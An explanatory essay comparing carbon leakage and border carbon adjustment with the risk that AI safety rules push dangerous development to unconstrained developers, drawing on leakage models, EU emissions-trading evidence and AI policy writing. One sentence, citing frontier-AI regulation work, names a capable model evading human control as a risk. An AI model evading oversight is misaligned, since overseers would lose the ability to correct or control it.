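# Carbon leakage and border carbon adjustment as a model for the leakage of risky AI development

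## What carbon leakage is and why it is compared with AI development

Carbon leakage occurs when climate policy in one country or region causes greenhouse gas emissions to rise elsewhere. The problem can arise wherever a rule binds some producers but not their competitors. Writers on artificial intelligence have raised a similar worry that if safety rules require only some companies to develop AI carefully, careless development may happen elsewhere. Governments have about two decades of experience with carbon leakage, which is the reason for the comparison.

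### Carbon prices and displaced emissions

A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2), or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a producer emits. A government can set the charge directly as a tax, or it can fix the total quantity of emissions and let a market find the price. The European Union chose the market in 2005 with its Emissions Trading System (EU ETS). Regulators cap the emissions of the plants in the system, issue allowances up to the cap, and require each plant to surrender one allowance for every tonne of CO2 it emits. Plants can trade these allowances. Suppose one steelworks can cut a tonne for €30 and another only for €90. If allowances trade at €60, the first cuts a tonne and sells its spare allowance to the second, so the reduction happens where it costs least. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) recounts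 that regulators at first issued too many allowances and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and emissions under the system are now down by roughly 47%.

Most of the world's emissions carry no carbon price. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, covering just over 29% of global emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne. So a factory that pays for its carbon may well compete with one that pays little or nothing. The carbon price raises the first factory's costs, some of its buyers switch to the cheaper foreign product, and part of the output it loses is produced abroad, which causes emissions there. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so the climate benefits less than the domestic figures suggest. The prospect of losing industry may also deter leaders from pricing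 carbon in the first place, as Moore (2026) points out in *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments*.

The European Commission's *Carbon leakage* describes the problem as companies relocating production to countries with weaker limits. Emissions can also rise abroad without relocation, because foreign rivals increase output at their existing plants or because falling European demand makes coal cheaper elsewhere. To keep production at home, the EU gives exposed industries some of their emission allowances for free, which is known as free allocation. The Commission judges exposure mainly by multiplying a sector's trade intensity (imports plus exports, divided by imports plus production) by its emissions intensity (emissions per unit of value added). A score above 0.2 counts as a significant risk. The list for 2021–30 names 63 sectors and sub-sectors, which produce about 94% of the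 industrial emissions in the EU's emissions trading system.

A border carbon adjustment leaves the carbon cost on domestic producers and puts a matching charge on imports, based on their embedded emissions (the greenhouse gases released in making them). The EU's version is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). According to the European Parliament's *Carbon leakage*, importers pay the difference between the carbon price in the country of production and the price of an EU allowance. If an allowance costs €70 and the foreign producer has already paid €20 a tonne at home, the importer owes €50 a tonne. The economist Catherine Wolfram and her co-authors note that such charges also address the related complaints that carbon pricing handicaps domestic firms and that other countries enjoy the climate benefit without paying for it.

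### The leakage rate

Economists express the size of the problem as a ratio:

leakage rate = emissions added elsewhere ÷ emissions cut at home

If a policy cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home but causes 15 extra tonnes abroad, the leakage rate is 15 ÷ 100, or 15%, and global emissions fall by 85 tonnes. At 100% leakage the policy doesn't reduce global emissions, and above 100% it increases them. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, describes cases in between. If emissions abroad rise by 95 tonnes, the policy still has a net benefit, but few politicians would want to defend it. If they rise by 20 or 30 tonnes, the policy is much less efficient but keeps most of its environmental benefit. The brief warns that a debate focused on the amount of leakage can defeat even a policy like this.

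Both numbers in the ratio are differences from what would have happened without the policy. If a foreign steel industry emits 15 tonnes more because its own cities are growing, none of that is leakage. Researchers can't observe the scenario without the policy, so they have to estimate it, which is difficult because energy prices and demand also change for unrelated reasons. Models made before a policy usually give higher leakage rates than studies of its actual effects.

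Resources for the Future also distinguishes leakage of carbon from leakage of production or investment. People often confuse the two, partly because an environmental argument makes protection for domestic industry easier to justify. Suppose a steelworks emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and loses orders for 50 tonnes of steel to a foreign mill. Home emissions fall by 100 tonnes. If the foreign mill emits 0.3 tonnes per tonne of steel, it adds 15 tonnes, and the leakage rate is 15% even though every lost order went abroad. If it emits 2.2 tonnes per tonne of steel, it adds 110 tonnes, and the rate is 110%. The steelworks loses the same orders in both cases, but total emissions fall by 85 tonnes in the first and rise by 10 tonnes in the second.

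### Developers, compute and copies

In AI, the producers that matter most are frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains why they might need their own rules. A sufficiently capable general-purpose model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, mount severe cyberattacks, or evade human control, and its developer may not discover these abilities until after release.

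Training a model of this kind takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. Compute is often counted in arithmetic operations, and Anderljung and colleagues mention 10^26 operations as one simple threshold for regulation. A drawback of this threshold is that better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

Compute also tempts people to borrow from carbon policy, because it is physical and cloud providers already meter it. Christoph proposes a cap on the total compute that developers may use for high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits under the cap. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run. But Christoph cautions that "compute is not harm". Tonnes of CO2 are interchangeable, but two training runs of equal size can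 produce models of very different danger.

Models also differ from steel in that people can copy them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the weights), so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. Weights can also leak without the developer's consent. When Meta announced its LLaMa model in February 2023, it let researchers apply for the weights, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A subtler route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example given by Anderljung and colleagues, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 using outputs from an OpenAI model to retrain LLaMa into an imitation of ChatGPT. The copy, called Alpaca, fell short of the larger model, but it shows how one developer's expensive work can lower another's costs.

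A constraint on frontier developers can come from a law, a voluntary pledge, or a public shareholder, such as a state investment fund that owns part of some developers and makes safety testing a condition of its support. Developers are constrained with respect to a requirement if it binds them, and unconstrained otherwise.

How a company can escape a constraint depends on the constraint's source. If a law governs training within a country's borders, a company can escape it by training abroad. A pledge binds only those who signed it, and only for as long as they keep to it. A shareholder's condition applies to the company wherever it puts its data centres, so the company can't escape it by moving a training run, but the condition doesn't bind rivals with different owners. A public shareholder's main concern is therefore what those rivals do.

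### The worry as its proponents state it

Anderljung and colleagues list the problem among the open questions about their proposal. They write that regulation could backfire if it leads AI companies to "move their activities to jurisdictions with less onerous rules", which they call regulatory flight. They see promise in applying the rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer trained them, because users are unlikely to move abroad to use a different chatbot and companies want to sell to them.

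That remedy depends on having a market companies don't want to lose, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, raises the concern that the United Kingdom's may be too small. More recently, Tshilidzi Marwala argued in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their work somewhere with looser rules, so that avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the word "leakage" for the same mechanism in taxation, where companies would respond to a tax on data centres by training and running their models in another state or country. None of these works measures how often developers have actually moved.

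AI companies have made a related argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports OpenAI as warning that "regulatory arbitrage", the exploitation of differences between rules, will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. In the original submission, sent to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI (2025) used the phrase to describe a competitive disadvantage rather than relocation. Among the advantages it thought China had in AI, it listed the chance to benefit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". It argued that state laws favour Chinese companies because they are easier to enforce against American ones. Abiri also quotes OpenAI's submission on British copyright law, which does address location, saying that companies weigh regulatory clarity and ease of compliance when they choose where to train.

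Abiri disputes this reasoning, especially the premise that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months, so the country is hardly a haven from regulation. In Britain, the financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme for new products, cut the time firms needed for authorisation by 40%. Abiri grants that bad regulation can be costly, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' expenses.

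This is decent evidence against the claim that any rule is ruinous. It is weaker evidence on whether AI work moves, because so much of it comes from finance, car-making and medicines. The Baidu case shows that Chinese developers face constraints of their own, but also that a government check can delay a developer by half a year, which is a long time in this industry.

### Customers moving and development moving

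By analogy with carbon leakage, AI leakage is risky AI development that unconstrained developers undertake only because others are constrained. *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (2025), from the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), covers literal carbon leakage from AI data centres, which is a separate subject.

Like the leakage rate, this definition compares what happens under a rule with what would have happened without it, which excludes many loose claims about leakage. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would train a dangerous model next year whatever American law says. An American safety rule may then cause American companies to lose their lead, which is serious if you think the lead protects anyone. But the rule has not caused leakage, because the laboratory would have trained the model anyway. OpenAI's complaint about state laws is mainly about who ends up ahead.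 To show leakage, it would have to show that the laws lead a rival to do something more dangerous, or to do it sooner.

There is evidence that AI developers who are behind catch up quickly. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular user ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If rivals would catch up that fast regardless of anyone's safety rules, much of what they build is not leakage. But a rival that close behind is also well placed to take any business a constrained developer gives up.

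A developer can take over a competitor's business without doing any more dangerous development. Suppose a law makes developer A spend three months testing each new model for weapons-related knowledge before release. A law firm doesn't want to wait, so it switches to developer B, which is outside the law's reach and already sells a model that can draft contracts. A has lost a customer, but nothing dangerous has been created. The switch matters for safety only if it leads to something further, such as B spending the new revenue on compute and training its next, untested model a year earlier than it otherwise could have. In that case, the earlier model is AI leakage. The lost contract is the counterpart of the steel order, and how much harm it causes depends on what B does next.

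Development can also move abroad without any customers switching developers. If the law covers only training inside the country, A can train in a data centre abroad, skip the tests, and keep serving the same law firm over the internet. Market-share figures would not change. Counting lost customers can therefore overstate AI leakage or miss it entirely.

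## How emissions move from constrained to unconstrained producers

A carbon price can raise emissions abroad by moving sales to foreign producers, making fossil fuel cheaper in the rest of the world, and steering new factories to other countries. It can also lower emissions abroad if it leads to cleaner technology that foreign producers adopt. These channels work through different prices and at different speeds, and a border charge affects only some of them.

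### Lost sales

Suppose a European steelworks emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and pays €70 for each tonne of CO2. The carbon price adds €140 to the cost of a tonne of steel. A foreign mill whose steel costs €100 more per tonne to make and ship could not compete in Europe before the carbon price, but can now undercut the steelworks by €40. *Climate Change Policy in the International Context* (Weisbach and Kortum, 2023) gives the general condition that production moves when any extra production cost abroad, plus shipping, is less than the tax. The steelworks is at the same disadvantage when it exports, because it pays for its emissions wherever its steel is sold.

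How many orders move depends on both the cost gap and how readily buyers switch suppliers. A builder may buy the cheapest steel beam, while a carmaker may stay with a supplier whose steel it has already tested. Economists model this with the Armington elasticity, which measures how easily buyers substitute between versions of a good from different countries. The higher it is, the more sales the home industry loses for a given cost gap.

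Fowlie and Reguant show in *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets* (2020) that leakage through this channel depends on how much foreign output rises when home output falls, which they call the market transfer rate, and on how much CO2 foreign producers emit per unit of that output. The European Commission's test for exposed industries is based on trade and on emissions at home, so it measures neither directly, and an industry that trades a great deal can still lose few customers when its costs rise.

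Import figures can mislead too. If a foreign mill sends Europe steel that it would otherwise have sold in Egypt, and no one replaces it there, European imports rise but foreign production does not. Fowlie and Reguant warn that estimates based on trade flows will then overstate the foreign response.

### Cheaper fuel

A carbon price also makes European factories and power stations burn less coal, oil and gas. The lower demand reduces the world price of these fuels, so users elsewhere burn more of them, even if no European company loses an order. For example, a power company in a country that sells nothing to Europe may burn more coal because coal has become cheaper.

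The size of the effect depends on how fuel producers react to the lower price. If they readily cut output, most of the fuel that Europe no longer wants stays in the ground, but if they keep producing, the price falls until someone else buys it. Böhringer, Fischer and Rutherford's *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited* cites several modelling studies in which this channel is the main source of leakage. It notes that those studies assume fuel producers compete freely and barely reduce output when prices fall, whereas OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, may hold back oil to support the price. In models that allow for this, leakage through the oil market shrinks drastically and can become negative.

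Expectations about future policy can also shift fuel use. An oil producer that expects strict climate policy in ten years may sell more oil now, while it still can. Resources for the Future describes this "green paradox" as a kind of leakage across time, since the policy increases emissions before it takes effect.

### New plants

A carbon price rarely makes companies close a working steelworks, because closing it would not recover the money they spent on the furnace. But when the furnace wears out, they can choose again where to build. *Supply-Side Crediting to Manage Climate Policy Spillover Effects* (Mehling, 2023) separates a short-term loss of market share from a long-term shift in where companies invest in new capacity and maintenance.

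Investors in a new plant consider the carbon price they expect over its life, which may be decades. So a company can decide to build abroad while the carbon price at home is still low, and the emissions will appear only after the plant opens. Once the plant is running, it may keep emitting even if the home country later drops its carbon price.

This makes the channel hard to measure. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) cites company-level studies that found little relocation under the EU's emissions trading system, although some sectors and types of company seem more exposed to investment leakage. According to Weisbach and Kortum, models tend to use short-run or medium-run responses, so leakage could be much higher if a gap between carbon prices lasted. Low leakage in the first years of a policy is therefore weak evidence about where companies will build their next plants.

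### Cleaner technology

A carbon price rewards anyone who finds a cheaper way to make low-carbon steel. If the new method becomes as cheap as the old one, foreign mills will adopt it even in countries without a carbon price. Emissions abroad then fall because of the policy at home.

If this fall is larger than the increases from the other channels, the leakage rate is negative. Suppose a carbon price cuts home emissions by 100 tonnes, and lost sales and cheaper fuel add 15 tonnes abroad. Foreign mills also adopt a furnace that the policy helped bring to market, and this cuts their emissions by 25 tonnes. Foreign emissions fall by 10 tonnes overall, so the leakage rate is −10% and global emissions fall by 110 tonnes.

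Fowlie and Reguant mention innovation as a possible cause of negative leakage, but their model covers only trade. Mehling thinks low-carbon electricity is close to matching the cost of conventional power, while low-carbon industrial processes are still much more expensive or unavailable at commercial scale. Companies also underinvest in low-carbon technology because others can copy what they learn without paying for it. Negative leakage is a real possibility, but relying on it for steel or cement in the near term would be unwise.

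### The replacement share

Displacement is easiest to calculate when a rule takes a quantity of a product off the market. Suppose a group of countries limits its oil production. The price of oil rises, so other producers pump more and buyers use less. The replacement share is the fraction of the cut that other producers make up.

It depends on three numbers:

- *s* is the unconstrained producers' share of the market.
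- *e* is their supply elasticity, the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%.
- *d* is the size of the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%.

Suppose the rule removes 1% of world supply and the price rises by *p* percent. Unconstrained producers then add *s* × *e* × *p* percent of the market, and buyers give up *d* × *p* percent. The price stops rising when the two together fill the gap:

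(*s* × *e* × *p*) + (*d* × *p*) = 1

so *p* = 1 ÷ (*s* × *e* + *d*). The part that unconstrained producers fill is *s* × *e* × *p*, which gives

replacement share = *s* × *e* ÷ (*s* × *e* + *d*)

*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) derives a more general formula in which every producer can respond to the price. The formula here is the case in which the constrained producers can't.

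If the constrained countries withdraw 1 million barrels a day from a market of 100 million, with *s* = 0.5, *e* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, the price rises by 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 1%. Unconstrained producers, who supply 50 million barrels, raise output by 1%, or half a million barrels, which replaces half of the withdrawn oil. Buyers reduce their purchases by 0.5%, which accounts for the other half million.

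The result changes a good deal with the supply elasticity, if *s* and *d* stay at 0.5:

| Supply elasticity (*e*) | Price rise | Replacement share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 33% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 80% |

When rivals can expand easily, a small price rise is enough for them to replace most of the lost output. When they can't, the price rises further and buyers cut back more. If the rule covers more producers, so that rivals' market share *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the replacement share at *e* = 1 falls from 50% to 29%.

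In the central estimates of Prest and colleagues, limits on oil drilling cut net emissions by 40–50% of those from the withdrawn oil. Other producers would replace every barrel, as opponents of the limits sometimes claim, only if buyers ignored the price completely (*d* = 0) or rivals could supply any amount at the current price. Prest and colleagues consider both conditions implausible.

The elasticities are uncertain. Over a few months both are close to zero, because drilling a well and replacing a car take time, so Prest and colleagues use long-run values. The supply elasticity should also describe producers who can still respond to a higher price, which excludes an oil field already pumping at full capacity, however large. Some older models of resource extraction assume that producers will eventually sell all their oil, so a higher price changes only when they sell it and long-run leakage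 is zero. Prest and colleagues reject that assumption, partly because cheap alternatives could leave some oil in the ground for good.

### From output to emissions

To turn displaced output into displaced emissions, multiply by the ratio of emission intensities:

leakage rate = replacement share × (foreign emissions per unit ÷ home emissions per unit)

If unconstrained producers replace half of the lost output and emit 1.5 times as much per unit as constrained producers, the leakage rate is 0.5 × 1.5 = 75%. If they emit half as much per unit as constrained producers, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

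If foreign producers replace half of the lost domestic output, the leakage rate exceeds 100%, meaning global emissions rise, only if they emit more than twice as much per unit as domestic producers. If they replace 80%, the threshold falls to 1.25 times as much.

A government that limits its dirtiest production first runs little risk of raising global emissions. Prest and colleagues estimate that oil from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kg of CO2-equivalent per barrel, from extraction through to use. Withdrawing a barrel cuts global emissions by about 350 kg if the replacement comes from a typical mix of oil fields, but by only 280 kg if it comes from other oil sands. Emissions could rise if oil from the sands replaced a cleaner light oil, although they think this is unlikely.

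*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) identifies cases in which leakage from a ban increases total emissions. Bitcoin mining depends on electricity more than on location, so a ban in a country with hydroelectric power would increase emissions if the miners moved to a country that relies on coal.

Differences in emissions intensity can also make it better to exempt some producers from a policy. Fowlie shows in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* that if the regulated companies pollute more than the exempt ones, extending the rule to everyone can raise emissions. The exemption gives the cleaner companies a cost advantage, which lets them take sales from the dirtier ones.

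Multiplying the replacement share by the intensity ratio overstates leakage from an ordinary carbon price, because producers can respond by making production cleaner as well as by producing less. Suppose a carbon price cuts a steel industry's emissions by 100 tonnes, of which 60 come from better furnaces and 40 from lower output. If foreign mills replace half the lost output and emit 1.5 times as much per tonne of steel, they add 0.5 × 1.5 × 40 = 30 tonnes, a leakage rate of 30%. If the whole cut came from lower output, as it would under a rule that only restricts output, the rate would be 75%.

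### Taxing emissions and limiting extraction

Most climate policies reduce the demand for fossil fuel. Economists call a policy supply-side if it limits production instead, for example by ending new oil leases on public land. A tax on emissions lowers the price of fuel, and foreign users respond by burning more. A limit on extraction raises the price, so foreign users burn less, but foreign producers extract more. Weisbach and Kortum call this extra foreign extraction "extraction leakage".

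A formula like the one above also applies to the tax. If *f* is the share of fuel that foreign users consume, the part of the saved fuel that they burn instead is *f* × *d* ÷ (*f* × *d* + *e*), where *e* now describes all fuel producers. Suppose half of the world's consumption and half of its production lie outside the policy, and *d* is 0.5. With a supply elasticity of 1, 20% of a cut in demand leaks through the fuel price, against 50% of a cut in extraction. With a supply elasticity of 0.25, the two figures swap places. So a limit on extraction is more vulnerable where foreign producers can expand easily, while a tax on emissions is more vulnerable where producers keep pumping whatever the price. (The tax can also cost the steelworks orders, which these figures leave out.)

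Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, argues that policymakers tend to raise leakage as an objection to supply-side policies and overlook it in demand-side ones. He proposes using both. If a country cuts both its oil consumption and its oil production by a million barrels, supply and demand still match at the old price, so foreign producers and consumers have no reason to change how much they produce or use.

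Weisbach and Kortum turn the same idea into a tax. To price a tonne of CO2 at $100, a country might charge $40 on extraction and $60 on emissions from production. The split depends on how strongly foreign producers and users react to the price of energy. In practice, the country would charge domestic extractors the full $100, refund them $60 on fuel they export, and charge importers $60 on fuel they bring in. Customs officers can do this far more easily for a barrel of oil than for a car, because they know how much carbon the barrel contains.

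The distinction between taxing a harm and restricting output also matters for AI, because a rule that makes a developer withhold a model restricts output, and rivals may supply a substitute.

### What a border charge can reach

A border charge acts on the first channel, lost sales. In the earlier example, the foreign mill would pay for its own emissions when it sold steel in Europe. If it also emitted 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, it would lose its €140 advantage.

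A charge on imports protects the steelworks only at home. To compete on equal terms abroad, the steelworks would also need a refund of the carbon price on its exports. According to Böhringer and colleagues, an import charge without such a refund can even hurt industries that import many of the charged goods and export much of their output. A machine manufacturer, for example, would pay more for imported steel and get no help against its rivals in foreign markets.

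The same limit applies to investment. A company deciding whether to build a steelworks in Spain or Morocco gains no carbon cost advantage by choosing Morocco if it plans to sell the steel in Europe and expects the import charge to last. If it plans to sell to customers in Africa, the charge gives it no reason to choose Spain.

A border charge can't stop leakage through fuel prices. Weisbach and Kortum explain that even with export refunds, the policy becomes a tax on the carbon in what people at home consume, which still reduces demand for fuel and lowers its price for everyone else. This is one reason border charges reduce leakage by only about a third in most models.

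A border charge also does little to spread clean technology. A foreign mill that never sells to Europe pays nothing, whichever furnace it uses. Unless its own country prices carbon, it will buy the cleaner furnace only if it is also cheaper.

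## How much carbon leaks, in models and in observed data

Simulations of climate policy in one group of countries usually give leakage rates of 5% to 25%. Studies of how companies behaved under the EU's emissions trading system mostly found less leakage, and several found none. But those companies faced low carbon prices and received many of their allowances for free, so the studies are weak evidence of how much carbon would leak if companies paid a high carbon price in full. Estimates for a few narrower policies, such as California's carbon market or a carbon tax in Denmark alone, exceed 40%.

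### How a simulation produces a leakage rate

Most simulated leakage rates come from computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, which describe the world economy with equations. In these models, industries in each region buy labour, machinery, fuel and one another's products, and households spend what they earn. Modellers set some parameters so that the model reproduces the production, trade and energy use of a real year. They take others, such as how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign steel, from earlier research.

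Modelers then add a carbon price in some regions, and a computer searches for new prices at which supply equals demand in every market. The result captures the combined effects of lost sales and cheaper fuel, along with changes in wages and household incomes. Comparing emissions with and without the carbon price gives the leakage rate. A partial equilibrium model works similarly but covers only one or a few industries and treats the rest of the economy as fixed, so it can miss interactions. Böhringer and Rosendahl show in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, for example, that leakage through lost sales and leakage through cheaper fuel reinforce each other.

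A model can estimate what would have happened without the policy, but the estimate depends on the model's equations, and it's often hard to tell which of them drive the result. Karney, Fullerton and Baylis (2025), in *A Model of the Model*, built simpler models to interpret three existing CGE models and identified seven separate economic determinants of leakage. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, point out that many models assume capital can't move between countries. This assumption excludes one channel of leakage entirely, investment in new plants abroad.

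### Simulated rates, with and without a border charge

The Energy Modeling Forum simulated the same policy in several CGE models using a common dataset. In its scenario, a coalition of developed countries acts alone to reduce global emissions by 10%. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) reports an average leakage rate of 12% across the models. When the coalition also charged imports for their carbon and refunded the carbon price on exports, the average fell to 8%.

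Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies dating from 2004 to 2012. Their averages are similar:

| | No border charge: range | No border charge: mean | Border charge: range | Border charge: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Modeling Forum | 5% to 19% | 12% | 2% to 12% | 8% |
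| Branger and Quirion (typical range) | 5% to 25% | 14% | −5% to 15% | 6% |

Individual leakage estimates in Branger and Quirion's sample range more widely, up to 41% without a border charge and from −41% to 27% with one, but all are far below 100%.

The two rows of the table are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support for a figure of 12–14% than it looks. Fourteen of the 25 studies appeared in the same journal issue as the Forum's comparison, and nearly all the CGE models rely on the same trade database. Branger and Quirion also note that modellers can see other people's results and adjust their own settings, which may bring the estimates closer together.

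They used a regression to see which features of a study are associated with higher leakage. The estimated rate falls by about 7 percentage points when the coalition grows from Europe, with 15% of world emissions, to a group that includes China and has 71%. Assuming that buyers switch easily rather than reluctantly between domestic and foreign goods adds about 3.4 points. The size of the emissions cut has no consistent effect. As Europe's target rises from 10% to 30%, leakage rises from 15.3% to 21% in one model and falls from 32% to 27% in another. The regression leaves about half of the variation between estimates unexplained.

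A newer meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues, covering 25 modelling studies of emissions trading systems, gives a higher mean leakage rate of 27%, with a range from −8.25% to 90%. The mean is higher partly because over a third of the studies don't use computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, and these often look only at electricity or a single carbon-intensive industry, where leakage can be high. CGE models in the sample give rates 17 percentage points lower than the others. Branger and Quirion found the reverse, with CGE models about 6 points higher, but they had few other models to compare.

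Wider coverage lowers leakage in this analysis too, by 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of global emissions that the policy covers. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage from the EU's lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the policy.

The effect of a border charge varies less between studies than the leakage rate does. The charge lowers the average leakage rate by 4 percentage points in the Forum's comparison, 6 in Branger and Quirion's regression, and 8 in Chen and colleagues' regression. Within any one set of models, the size of the reduction still depends on the charge's design. In Branger and Quirion's regression, extending the charge from heavy industry to all sectors lowers leakage by a further 11 points, and adding export refunds lowers it by 4. Böhringer and colleagues also trace differences between simulations to the charge's design,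 to how strongly supply and demand respond to prices, and to the data on each country's production and trade.

### Companies under the EU's carbon price

Many researchers estimate the effect of a policy already in force with a difference-in-differences design, which compares regulated companies with similar unregulated ones over the same years. If emissions fall by 10% at the regulated companies and by 4% at the unregulated ones, the researchers attribute the 6-point difference to the policy.

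*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) applied this design to the companies that could move emissions most easily. A multinational with plants in Germany and Turkey can shift production between them without building anything. The data came from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that surveys companies on behalf of investors and records their emissions by region. The sample covers 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014. The researchers compared the 261 that owned at least one plant in the EU's trading system with the rest, some of which had European plants in the same industries that were too small for the system to cover.

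If regulated companies had moved emissions abroad, Europe's share of their total emissions should have fallen faster than in the comparison group. The difference was close to zero, both overall and among manufacturers in industries the EU considers exposed. Companies with operations in countries with lax climate policy didn't behave differently either. Regulated companies did cut their European emissions by about 9% relative to the comparison group, with no significant rise elsewhere.

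The result rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. The researchers calculate that their data can't rule out a shift of up to 14.4% of the European cuts to the same companies' plants abroad, which is about the average leakage rate in the simulations. Simulated rates also include leakage through cheaper fuel, which this design can't detect because fuel prices fall for regulated and unregulated companies alike. And if a regulated company loses an order to a Turkish rival, the rival's extra emissions don't appear in the company's accounts. The study is therefore compatible with a typical CGE model, although people often cite it as evidence that the models are wrong.

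Trade data can show sales lost to other companies. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), whose study Dechezleprêtre and colleagues summarise, tested whether the carbon price increased the EU's net imports of manufactured goods. They found no increase, whether they measured imports by value or by embedded emissions. Earlier studies of cement, steel and aluminium reached the same result. However, according to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Kuusi (2024) used newer data on the carbon in imports and found a small amount of leakage from the EU system.

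### Investment in new plants

Evidence of leakage is stronger for investment. Koch and Basse Mama (2019) matched German multinationals regulated under the EU's emissions trading system with similar companies outside it, and found that regulation led a small group to invest more outside Europe. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2022) note in *Environmental Policy and Investment Location* that this group did not come from the industries that the EU lists as exposed to leakage. They had less heavy equipment and could move more easily. A similar study of Italian manufacturers found that regulation slightly increased the number of new subsidiaries abroad and had a larger effect on production at foreign subsidiaries.

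D'Arcangelo and Galeotti instead compared regulated companies with one another, according to how much each depended on energy, using investments in entirely new plants from 2005 to 2012. A company that can't easily use less fuel has more to gain from building where carbon emissions aren't priced. They found that a higher carbon price made companies, especially the most polluting ones, less likely to build in Europe, but diverted little investment in total. The effect disappeared when they ignored differences between companies in the same industry, which may be why studies of industry averages miss it.

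Even a small amount of diverted investment can matter for emissions, because by one estimate the same investment can produce up to 15 times the emissions in a country with cheap coal and oil and no carbon price.

Chen and colleagues pooled the observational studies of emissions trading systems in Europe, the United States, China and Japan that they judged least prone to bias:

| What the studies measured | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
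|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions moved within companies | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment outside the system | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

The rows use different units and none of the figures is a leakage rate, so we can't compare their sizes. Only the interval for investment, the channel that many models leave out, excludes zero.

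### Low prices and free allowances

The European results come from years in which carbon cost companies little. The price of an allowance fell from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013. According to *Carbon intensity and corporate performance* (Cameron and Garrone, 2024), most industrial sectors also received more free allowances between 2008 and 2012 than they needed to cover their emissions. The financial crisis had reduced production, and companies could also use credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries.

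Free allocation is a confounder here. The EU gave the most protection to the industries it thought most likely to leak. If those industries didn't leak, the reason may be that a carbon price doesn't drive production abroad, or that the free allowances kept it at home.

In the earlier example, a carbon cost of €140 per tonne of steel let a foreign mill with €100 of extra costs undercut the steelworks. Suppose the government gives the steelworks 1.8 of the 2 allowances it needs for every tonne of steel it makes. It then has to buy only 0.2, which costs €14 at €70 an allowance, and the foreign mill can no longer undercut it. The steelworks still gains €70 for each tonne of CO2 it avoids, because it can sell the spare allowance. In the trade model of Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli (2024), free allowances can even reverse leakage without weakening the incentive to cut emissions.

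The protection is weaker if the number of free allowances doesn't depend on output. In the EU's first two trading phases, up to 2012, governments based the number on past emissions. A steelworks with a fixed allocation could make less steel and sell the allowances it no longer needed, so each tonne it made still cost it €140 in lost allowance sales. This kind of free allocation protects profits, and it may discourage a company from closing a plant if closing it would mean losing the allowances. In theory it does much less to protect sales, so it probably can't explain all of the missing leakage in those years.

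The low price may be the larger part of the explanation. At €4 an allowance, the steelworks' full carbon cost is €8 per tonne of steel. If it gets four-fifths of its allowances for free, the share D'Arcangelo and Galeotti give for cement and steel, it pays €1.60 per tonne. Neither amount would shift many orders to foreign producers. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti add that cement and steel producers barely reduced their emissions, which also means there was little domestic reduction for higher emissions abroad to offset.

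*Addressing Carbon Leakage* (2024), a guide from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, cites Verde's 2020 review for the point that early studies may have found little leakage because carbon prices were low and free allocation was generous. According to Cameron and Garrone, Verde also suggests that companies could pass carbon costs on to their customers. Since the EU extended its system in 2013, it has covered most large industrial plants, so researchers have few similar unregulated plants to compare them with. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the years when the policy was weakest.

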